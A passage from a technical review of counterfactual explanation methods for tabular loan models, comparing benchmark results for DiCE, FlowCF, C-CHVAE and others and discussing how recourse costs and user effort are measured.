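CEL ranks DiCE first for sparsity, while Panagiotou and Ntoutsi find that it changes most numerical features. The two results are compatible, mainly because CEL counts numerical and categorical features together. On Adult, DiCE changed 77% of the four numerical features and 1% of the eight categorical ones, or 26% of all twelve. FlowCF changed 25% of the numerical features and 49% of the categorical ones, or 41% overall. DiCE is therefore sparser than FlowCF by CEL's measure, even though it changed a larger share of the numerical features.

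The same calculation for the other mixed datasets favours FlowCF:

| Share of all features changed | DiCE | C-CHVAE | FlowCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 26% | 48% | 41% |
| Bank marketing | 45% | 56% | 30% |
| Credit default | 62% | 70% | 24% |
| Lending Club | 65% | 71% | 47% |

DiCE changed fewer features than C-CHVAE on all four datasets, and also fewer than REVISE, TABCF and DiCoFlex. CEL does not include FlowCF, so DiCE can rank as the sparsest method in CEL while changing more than half of the features on some datasets.

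Differences in software may also contribute. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi ran DiCE through the CARLA library, whose version rounds categories after every step and so rarely changes them. CEL uses the original DiCE library. According to the *DICE* page of CEL's documentation, the benchmark's code selects the gradient-based search, turns on the final pass that undoes small numerical changes, and declares the input columns continuous. If the benchmark ran this code on mixed data, DiCE would have treated categories as numbers, without the penalty and rounding it usually applies to them, and the final pass could have undone small changes in the categorical columns too.

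One function on the same page explains only the first five records it receives. The published code may differ from the code that produced the results, so anyone relying on CEL's scores for DiCE should first check whether this limit affected them.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a change. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi count any difference, however small, so a rise in income from 30,000 to 30,004 counts as much as a rise to 50,000. On the credit default data, DiCE changed 90% of the numerical features, but by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations each, while FlowCF changed 21% by an average of 0.23. With the standard deviation from the loan example, these averages would be income changes of about 1,800 and 3,500.

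Sanderson and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds a tolerance that the user sets. With a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations, the count would exclude a typical DiCE change on the credit default data but include a typical FlowCF change. Individual changes vary, so the averages don't show which method would change fewer features under this tolerance. Ignoring small changes makes sense if the count is meant to reflect how much an applicant has to do, but an exact count better reflects how long a list they have to read.

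### Which counterfactuals enter the average?

Studies differ in how they score a method's failures to find a valid counterfactual. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi exclude these failures from every score except validity. On the credit default data, REVISE succeeded for 221 people, FlowCF for 841 and DiCE for all 1,000. REVISE's average numerical change of 0.23 standard deviations is therefore based on fewer than a quarter as many people as DiCE's 0.11. If REVISE succeeded mostly for people close to approval, who need only small changes, its average looks better than it would across all 1,000 people. Karimi and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of MACE by comparing two methods only on people for whom both succeeded.

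Zhang and colleagues define distance as an average over all counterfactuals, including failures, which can flatter a method in a different way. A search that stops before it reaches the boundary has moved the input only a little, so it lowers the average. In their tests on four mixed datasets, Wachter and colleagues' method had the smallest distance every time:

| Dataset | Distance, Wachter | Valid, Wachter | Distance, Zhang and colleagues | Valid, Zhang and colleagues |
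|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.34 | 60% | 0.59 | 99% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.03 | 73% | 0.18 | 99% |
| Adult | 0.27 | 57% | 0.85 | 94% |
| Law school | 0.17 | 58% | 0.81 | 99% |

The search failed in 27% to 43% of cases, which may account for part of the advantage. The distance also covers only numerical features, so changing a category does not increase it.

A third option is to rank the methods for each person and give a failure the worst rank. Mazzine and Martens did this in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data* (2021), the first large comparison, covering ten methods and 22 datasets. They illustrate the effect with two invented algorithms and 20 cases. When they succeed, the first leaves 90% of features unchanged on average and the second only 60%. But the first fails so often that its average rank is worse, at 1.75 compared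 with 1.25 for the second.

Their study also shows how much depends on the definition of success. They explained 3,925 predictions of neural networks with one hidden layer, 1,000 of them on five mixed datasets. At first, a counterfactual only had to change the predicted class. They then also required it to be realistic, meaning that every number lies within the observed range, every one-hot feature has exactly one category, and known formulas between features still hold. On the mixed data, the results were:

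| Method | Access | Valid | Valid and realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | gradients | 90% | under 12% |
| SEDC | outputs | 86% | 11% |
| CADEX | gradients | 80% | 60% |

Before the stricter test, Growing Spheres was the closest method on mixed data, with an average Euclidean distance of 0.59, compared with 1.85 for SEDC, the second closest. But Growing Spheres treats one-hot columns as ordinary numbers, so it can reach the other class by giving a category a fractional value. Across all 22 datasets, 77% of its counterfactuals failed the stricter test. Under that test, CADEX had the best ranks for distance on mixed data, mostly because it succeeded so often, although its average distance was 11.25, about five times SEDC's.

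The lead in proximity thus passed from a query-only method to a gradient-based one, though neither method had changed. The comparison used default settings and 2021 software, so it is a poor guide to how these methods perform now. Its lesson about invalid categories still applies, because an applicant cannot become a 40% homeowner, and the distance to one does not measure a change the applicant could make. Mazzine and Martens left out actionability, partly because a table of records does not show how a person's features can change over time.

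### Measures that resemble a method's own objective

PPCEF's high log-density is partly a result of its design. CEL scores plausibility with a normalising flow, and PPCEF uses the same kind of flow to keep its counterfactuals in dense regions. In the example that Furman and colleagues publish with the CEL library, the same flow guides PPCEF and then scores its results. CEL and PPCEF also come from members of the same research group. C-CHVAE's high density is stronger evidence of plausibility, because its search uses a separate autoencoder.

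FlowCF has a similar advantage. Its training penalises the number of open gates and the size of the numerical changes, and these penalties closely match the experiment's sparsity and proximity scores. This doesn't invalidate the result, since FlowCF is designed to make few and small changes. But its training also penalises changes of category, and on that measure it did worse than DiCE, REVISE and C-CHVAE.

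The test of GradCFA, the gradient-based method of Sanderson and colleagues, goes further. They score it on the proximity, sparsity, plausibility and diversity terms of its own loss, together with the model's confidence in the desired class. On credit approval data with 4 numerical and 10 categorical features, they compared it with two older gradient-based methods and with CARE, the genetic search of Rasouli and Yu:

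| Measure | GradCFA | Wachter | DiCE | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Plausibility (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Diversity (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Confidence (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Overall average (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

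The overall average subtracts the first three scores from 1 and gives all five measures equal weight. On the first three alone, Wachter and colleagues' method and GradCFA both score 0.77, so GradCFA's lead comes from diversity and confidence. Neither clearly helps an applicant who wants one small change, since higher confidence usually requires a larger change.

CARE, the only method in the table that just queries the model, made the largest and least sparse changes, but its counterfactuals were more plausible than those from DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' method. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a genetic search with gradient-based methods on mixed data, and the whole dataset has only 690 records.

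Sanderson and colleagues also chose GradCFA's settings by trying many values on the same test set they used for the final scores. This tends to favour GradCFA, because the chosen settings may suit those particular records. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi tuned FlowCF by hand but kept one configuration for all six datasets, which left less room to fit it to each one. Zhang and colleagues ran the older methods with the CARLA library's default settings. A carefully tuned new method will often beat older methods run that way.

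A plausibility measure can also mislead by rating artificial records above real ones. Zhang and colleagues use IM1, which divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by that of one trained on the original class. Lower values are supposed to mean a more plausible counterfactual. On the law school data, FACE, which returns real records, scored 1.31. C-CHVAE and Zhang and colleagues' own method, which both generate artificial records, scored 0.95 and 0.89. IM1 seems to favour records that are typical of the target class and easy to reconstruct, whether or not they are real.

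Distances can also mislead when numerical changes are divided by a measure of each feature's spread, because one feature that hardly varies can then decide how the methods rank. Mazzine and Martens scale changes this way, and some of their average distances run into the millions, probably because of such features.

### The same dataset can be a different test

Zhang and colleagues and Panagiotou and Ntoutsi both used CARLA's versions of Wachter and colleagues' method, REVISE and C-CHVAE, and both tested them on Adult and Lending Club. The share of valid counterfactuals still differed widely:

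| Dataset and method | Zhang and colleagues | Panagiotou and Ntoutsi |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, Wachter | 57% | 95% |
| Adult, REVISE | 58% | 88% |
| Lending Club, Wachter | 60% | 83% |
| Lending Club, REVISE | 99% | 78% |
| Lending Club, C-CHVAE | 99% | 84% |

On Lending Club, Wachter and colleagues' method was far less reliable than REVISE in one study and slightly more reliable in the other.

The two experiments use versions of the Adult dataset with different columns. Zhang and colleagues' version has nine numerical features and two categorical ones, while the version in the FlowCF experiment has four and eight. A search that changes only numerical features has more than twice as many to change in the first version, although it did worse there. The classifiers also differ. Zhang and colleagues explain a network with the same architecture as their diffusion model, while Panagiotou and Ntoutsi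 explain an ordinary neural network. Either difference could affect the results more than the choice between two methods, so a ranking from one paper is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on a bank's own data and model.

### Does access to the model explain the differences?

Gradient-based and model-agnostic methods usually differ in several ways, such as their cost function and how they handle categorical inputs. The best evidence on the effect of access to gradients therefore comes from comparing pairs of methods that are otherwise similar.

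REVISE and C-CHVAE both search a latent space, REVISE with gradients and C-CHVAE with queries. In the FlowCF experiment, they changed nearly the same share of features, but C-CHVAE changed numerical features slightly less (0.76 standard deviations compared with 0.82) and produced valid counterfactuals more often. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, C-CHVAE had the smaller numerical distance on three of four datasets. The two methods use different autoencoders, so these results don't isolate the effect of gradients, but they show no sign that gradients brought the counterfactuals closer to the original inputs.

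Mazzine and Martens come nearer to a direct test. They ran ALIBIC, a gradient-based search from the Alibi library, once with the network's internal gradients and once with gradients estimated from its outputs. These are the average ranks among the ten methods, where lower is better:

| Measure | Numerical data, internal | Numerical data, estimated | Mixed data, internal | Mixed data, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
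| Coverage | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Sparsity | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Euclidean distance | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

Access to the model's internals made no difference to the quality of the results on numerical data, but the model-agnostic version did clearly better on mixed data. Having less information is unlikely to help in itself, so the two versions probably differ in other ways, such as how the code handles categories. Failures also get the worst rank on every measure, so the difference in coverage widens the gaps on the other two measures. When counterfactuals had to be realistic, the ranks for distance on mixed data were 5.9 and 5.4, and both versions rarely succeeded.

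Sparsity depends even less on access to gradients. *xai-cola* (2026) presents a library that removes changes from counterfactuals produced by different generators. In its experiments, this reduced the number of modified features by up to 50%. A comparison of raw outputs therefore partly measures which methods include such a removal step. DiCE has one for numerical features, while REVISE and C-CHVAE return the decoder's output directly.

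Where a method searches seems to explain proximity and feasibility better than whether it uses gradients. Methods that adjust the input directly and try only to cross the decision boundary, such as CADEX and Wachter and colleagues' method, tend to stay close to the original input but may end up where data are sparse. Methods that use a model of the data, such as C-CHVAE and PPCEF, reach denser regions. C-CHVAE needs only the classifier's outputs, while PPCEF needs gradients, so methods with either kind of access can reach these regions.

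The design of the search and the quality of the code evidently affect speed at least as much as access to the model's internals. Seldon describes methods with this access as typically faster, and estimating gradients from outputs does take extra queries. But Zhang and colleagues measured almost the same time for 100 explanations on Adult with two gradient-based methods, Wachter and colleagues' (1.1 seconds) and REVISE (1.2), as with the model-agnostic C-CHVAE (1.3). In CEL, C-CHVAE was the fastest of the seven main methods.

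All these studies explain neural networks or logistic regressions, because the gradient-based methods need a model with gradients. They therefore leave out models without usable gradients, for which query-only methods matter most. *DISCOVER* (2026) points out that tree-based models remain strong on mixed data, and that preprocessing steps such as sorting incomes into bands can block gradients even when the model is a neural network. The benchmark of WhatIf, NICE and MOC included random forests and boosted trees, but all the methods it compared were query-only.

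A bank that uses a random forest could still run a gradient-based method on a differentiable approximation of the forest, then check the resulting counterfactuals on the forest itself. Comparing them with counterfactuals from NICE or MOC, under the same cost function, would be a fairer test of gradient-based and model-agnostic methods on such a model, but none of the comparisons above does this.

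## Do the computed costs match the effort people face?

The nearest counterfactual may not be the easiest change to make, because distance depends only on what the records contain, while effort depends on the person. Two applicants with identical records get the same counterfactual with the same computed cost, even if one works for a growing company and the other for an employer that has frozen pay. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* gives the example of a bank customer who could get a loan by cutting monthly expenses, but who spends the money on treatment for a disabling illness. The bank cannot infer this from the customer's profile.

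Effort also depends on the direction of a change. Moving from renting to owning takes a deposit and a mortgage, while an owner who wants to rent mainly has to sell. Gower's distance, HEOM and the MAD-weighted distance with a mismatch rule assign the same cost to both moves. Capturing the difference requires a separate cost for each direction, or six costs for three types of housing. Some exact methods accept such costs, but someone has to supply them.

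### Percentile shifts

One proposal is to measure a change by how many other people it would overtake. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define two costs of this kind. Let Q_j(v) be the share of people whose value for feature j is v or lower. The maximum percentile shift is

max_j | Q_j(x′_j) − Q_j(x_j) |

and the total log-percentile shift is

Σ_j | log( (1 − Q_j(x′_j)) / (1 − Q_j(x_j)) ) |

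The printed version of the second formula lacks the absolute value, which would make the cost of every rise negative.

Suppose that an income of 30,000 is at the 40th percentile of the bank's data, 50,000 at the 80th, 60,000 at the 90th and 80,000 at the 98th. The same rise of 20,000 then has these costs for the applicant and for someone who earns twice as much:

| | 30,000 to 50,000 | 60,000 to 80,000 |
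|---|---|---|
| Range-scaled difference | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Percentile shift | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Log-percentile shift | 1.10 | 1.61 |

The range-scaled difference is the same for both people. The percentile shift is five times as large for the applicant, who would overtake 40% of people, as for the higher earner, who would overtake 8%. The log-percentile shift is larger for the higher earner because it depends on the proportional drop in the share of people ahead. That share would fall from 10% to 2% for the higher earner, a fifth of its original size, and from 60% to 20% for the applicant, a third of its original size.

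The two formulas therefore give different answers about who faces the harder task. Ustun and colleagues propose the maximum shift for auditing models and the log version for advising individuals, on the grounds that a rise is harder from a higher starting point. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) uses a symmetrised version that also assigns high costs to changes at the bottom of the distribution. Each assumption is plausible for some people, but a table of incomes doesn't show how hard it was to reach each income.

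Percentiles also work poorly for categories. Housing types have no order, so they have no percentiles. A yes-or-no column for home ownership has percentiles, but the shift from "no" to "yes" equals the share of people who own a home. If 40% own one, the computed cost of buying one is 0.40, and it rises to 0.90 if 90% do, even though the change is then more common. The log version gives an infinite cost, because nobody is above "yes". Both formulas also assign the same cost to a change and its reverse. By default, they treat a shift of one percentile as equally hard in every feature, although Ustun and colleagues let an expert adjust this.

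### Asking which change is harder

Few people could say how many times harder it is to raise their income than to shorten a loan, but many could say which is harder. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, the paper that introduced AReS, turn such answers into costs with the Bradley–Terry model. If β_i and β_j are the costs of features i and j, the probability that an expert judges i harder to change is

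p_ij = e^β_i / (e^β_i + e^β_j)

If 80% of answers rate income as harder to change than loan duration, the difference between their costs is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

The experts' answers determine only the differences between feature costs, which matters when a method adds those costs up. Suppose the costs are 1.50 for housing, 1.00 for income and −0.39 for duration. B, which changes only housing, then costs 1.50, and C, which changes income and duration, costs 0.61. Adding 1 to every feature's cost fits the answers equally well, but it raises B to 2.50 and C to 2.61, which reverses their order. A method that adds costs therefore needs some other basis for setting the zero point.

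AReS also gives each feature a single cost, which applies to everyone and to changes in either direction. It measures the size of a change separately and counts any change of category as one step, the same as moving income into the next band. In the experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju generated the feature comparisons that determine these costs at random instead of asking experts, so the results don't show whether the costs match anyone's experience.

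*Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2024) explains why ranking features by how easy they are to change isn't enough to compare plans. It compares a plan that changes loan amount and age with one that changes address and income. If the ease values are 10 for loan amount, 3 for address, 2 for income and 1 for age, the first plan has a 55% probability of being the easier one. If the values for address and income are instead 9 and 8, the ranking is the same, but the probability falls to 32%.

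They also suggest asking people to compare whole plans, because nobody can sensibly say whether race or national origin is easier to change. In simulations with 20 features, such comparisons were enough to recover the costs of individual features. This test had no human participants either.

### Learning one person's costs

PEAR, the method that *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* introduces, learns costs from the person who needs the advice. Its cost for changing feature k is

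w_k |s′_k − s_k| + Σ_j w_jk s_j

where s_k is the current value, s′_k the new one and w_k the person's own weight. The sum covers other features that make this change easier or harder, such as the person's job when the change is a pay rise.

Suppose each extra 10,000 of income takes an applicant 1 unit of effort, getting a permanent job takes 0.5, and having that job reduces the effort of getting a pay rise by 0.8. A rise of 20,000 alone then takes 2 units, while getting the permanent job first and then the rise takes 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, so two changes take less effort than one. A cost function that only counts changed features would always rank the single change as easier. The order also matters, because getting the rise first and then the job would take 2.5 units.

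PEAR starts with a probability distribution over the weights. In each round it shows the person some options, typically two to four, and updates the distribution after they choose. For example, suppose the applicant is equally likely to find a pay rise or a shorter loan harder, and people pick the option that is easier for them 80% of the time. If the applicant picks the shorter loan, the probability that they find a pay rise harder goes up to 80%. A second such choice raises it to 94%. PEAR selects the options for which the person's choice should be most informative.

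According to the paper, PEAR's plans cost up to 50% less than those of methods that aren't tailored to the user, after a handful of questions. These costs are computed with the formula above, so a lower cost means less effort only if the formula describes effort well. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) builds a similar approach into an interface that asks people to choose between options.

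In UFCE, the user sets limits instead of preferences, listing the features that may change and giving a lower and upper bound for each. If the applicant allows an income of up to 40,000 and a loan of at least 40 months, C remains possible, but A and B do not. Within these bounds, UFCE still uses an ordinary distance, which ignores how close a change is to the limit of what the applicant can manage. UFCE handles only categorical features with two values, and Suffian and colleagues tested it with simulated user feedback.

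A method from September 2026 replaces the units of the data with the person's own vocabulary. Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, use "expert" for whoever receives the explanation. That person describes each numerical feature with terms such as low, medium and high, which can overlap at the edges. The method, DiCE_f, converts a value x into

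ψ(x) = (I(x) − μ(x)) / (f − 1)

where f is the number of terms, I(x) is the position of the term whose core x has most recently reached, and μ(x) is how well that term fits, from 0 to 1. DiCE's search then minimises distances between these converted values.

Suppose the applicant calls incomes up to 25,000 low, incomes from 35,000 to 50,000 medium, and incomes from 70,000 high, with gradual transitions between them. Their income of 30,000 is half low and half medium, so ψ is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. At both 35,000 and 50,000, ψ is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Raising income by 5,000 therefore has the same cost as raising it by 20,000, since both lead to a "medium" income.

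This makes sense if the aim is to avoid changes that people would not notice. On data about flight delays, every change in DiCE_f's counterfactuals altered the description of the feature, as the design guarantees. The same was true of only 30.8% of ordinary DiCE's counterfactuals. But the method does not measure effort, because a noticeable change is not necessarily harder to make than an unnoticeable one. Bensalem and colleagues also assume that people notice every change of category, and their user study is still under way.

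### What people understand

Experiments with people have mostly measured understanding. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 participants to predict the output of a simulated app that judged whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. The app used three numerical features (units of alcohol, body weight and drinking time) and two categorical ones (gender and full or empty stomach).

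Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that Sarah would have been under the limit if she had drunk three units instead of four. Another saw a causal explanation, for example that she was over the limit because she drank four units. A control group saw only a description of the outcome. All participants then judged 40 new cases without help, and finally rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app, each out of 40.

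| | Counterfactual | Causal | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals led to significantly more correct predictions than descriptions did, but not significantly more than causal explanations did. They scored significantly higher on satisfaction and trust than causal explanations, but not significantly higher than descriptions. People can evidently prefer one type of explanation to another without learning significantly more from it.

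Participants predicted more accurately on questions about categorical features, and they improved between the two phases only on these features. The improvement did not depend on the type of explanation, so it may come more from practice with the features than from the explanations. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters. Gender and stomach fullness had two values each, while drinking time took 60 in the study.

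If categorical changes are easier to understand, a method could favour them over numerical ones, but people can't always make the changes they understand. For example, participants were most accurate about gender, which drivers can't change to get under the limit.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports that Warren and colleagues followed this up in 2023 with two experiments involving more than 330 participants. In those experiments, counterfactuals improved accuracy more than causal explanations did, and people found categorical changes easier to interpret than a mixture of categorical and numerical ones.

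In another study involving Keane, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain a model's errors by editing handwritten digits and simple drawings. People made larger edits than the smallest possible ones, bringing the image closer to a typical member of the other class. Drawing an extra line takes little effort, so this is evidence about what people find meaningful, not about what they find hard.

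### Do people choose the nearer option?

Choudhury and colleagues come closer to testing effort, by asking people which of two changes they would rather make to get a loan. They use the weighted distance

Σ w_i |x_i − x′_i| / range_i

where w_i is the difficulty of changing feature i. In a pilot study, they set the weights themselves and gave 20 online workers 20 pairs of options. In each pair, one option was nearer under the ordinary range-scaled distance and the other under the weighted one.

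In pairs where the ordinary distance and the researchers' weighted distance ranked the options differently, participants chose the option with the smaller ordinary distance about 64% of the time. Treating all features as equally hard therefore matched participants' choices better than the researchers' informed guess at the weights. The ordinary distance might do better or worse on other pairs.

The guess failed partly because people differ. One participant would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less. Two others agreed that the loan amount was the easiest thing to change, but one considered education the hardest and the other the credit score.

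In the main study, 41 people each compared 25 pairs of options, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each person's weights from these choices. In a later session, the same people chose between an option with a smaller ordinary distance and one with a smaller personal distance, and they picked the latter 80.2% of the time. The weights came from earlier choices, so this result tests how well they predict new ones. However, the loans were imaginary, and the researchers recruited partly through student mailing lists and personal contacts. The choices show what people expect to find acceptable, which may differ from the time and money a change would take.

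The interviews also revealed limits that a weighted sum cannot express. One participant said that an income rise of more than 20% would require a new job. For the loan applicant, that limit would be 36,000, which would rule out A, however low its computed cost, but not C. Choudhury and colleagues therefore propose removing options beyond a person's limits before comparing the rest by personal distance. This rule predicted 27 of 32 choices, but they developed it from the same data.

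### The case for simple distances

A simple distance can be computed from the application alone. Learning how much effort each change would take a particular applicant means asking more questions, and the answers could reveal an illness or family plans to the bank that is deciding on the loan.

Simple distances are also easier to audit. Ustun and colleagues compared a credit model trained on people of all ages with one trained without anyone under 35. For young adults, the median cost of approval was a percentile shift of 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. Both models were tested with the same cost function, permitted changes and approval rate, so the gap came from the models. If each person's answers had determined the costs, a gap between groups could also reflect differences in how people answered.

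A method can partly make up for a crude distance measure by offering several options, so that the person can choose one without explaining why. Ustun and colleagues list the change with the lowest computed cost for each combination of features. In one of their examples, a person could get credit by paying $790, by keeping a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one, or by paying $515 and having one more zero-balance month.

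These arguments are strongest for audits, because anyone can recompute a fixed distance and check whether one group must make larger changes than another to get a different prediction. But equal distances do not mean equal effort, since a shift of 20 percentiles may be much harder for people who are ill or have children to look after.

A list of counterfactuals is useful as individual advice only if it contains something the person can do. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* argues that a list drawn up without the person's input may contain no easy option, and that people can compare only a few options at a time. In the German credit example, all 82 of MOC's valid counterfactuals shortened the loan, which would not help someone who needs the full 48 months to repay it.

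Letting people state their limits addresses part of this problem without requiring much personal data. An applicant can tell the bank, without giving a reason, that their income cannot exceed 36,000, and the method can then search within that limit. The method would still rank the remaining options by a simple distance, and in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot study, people rejected the nearer option about a third of the time.
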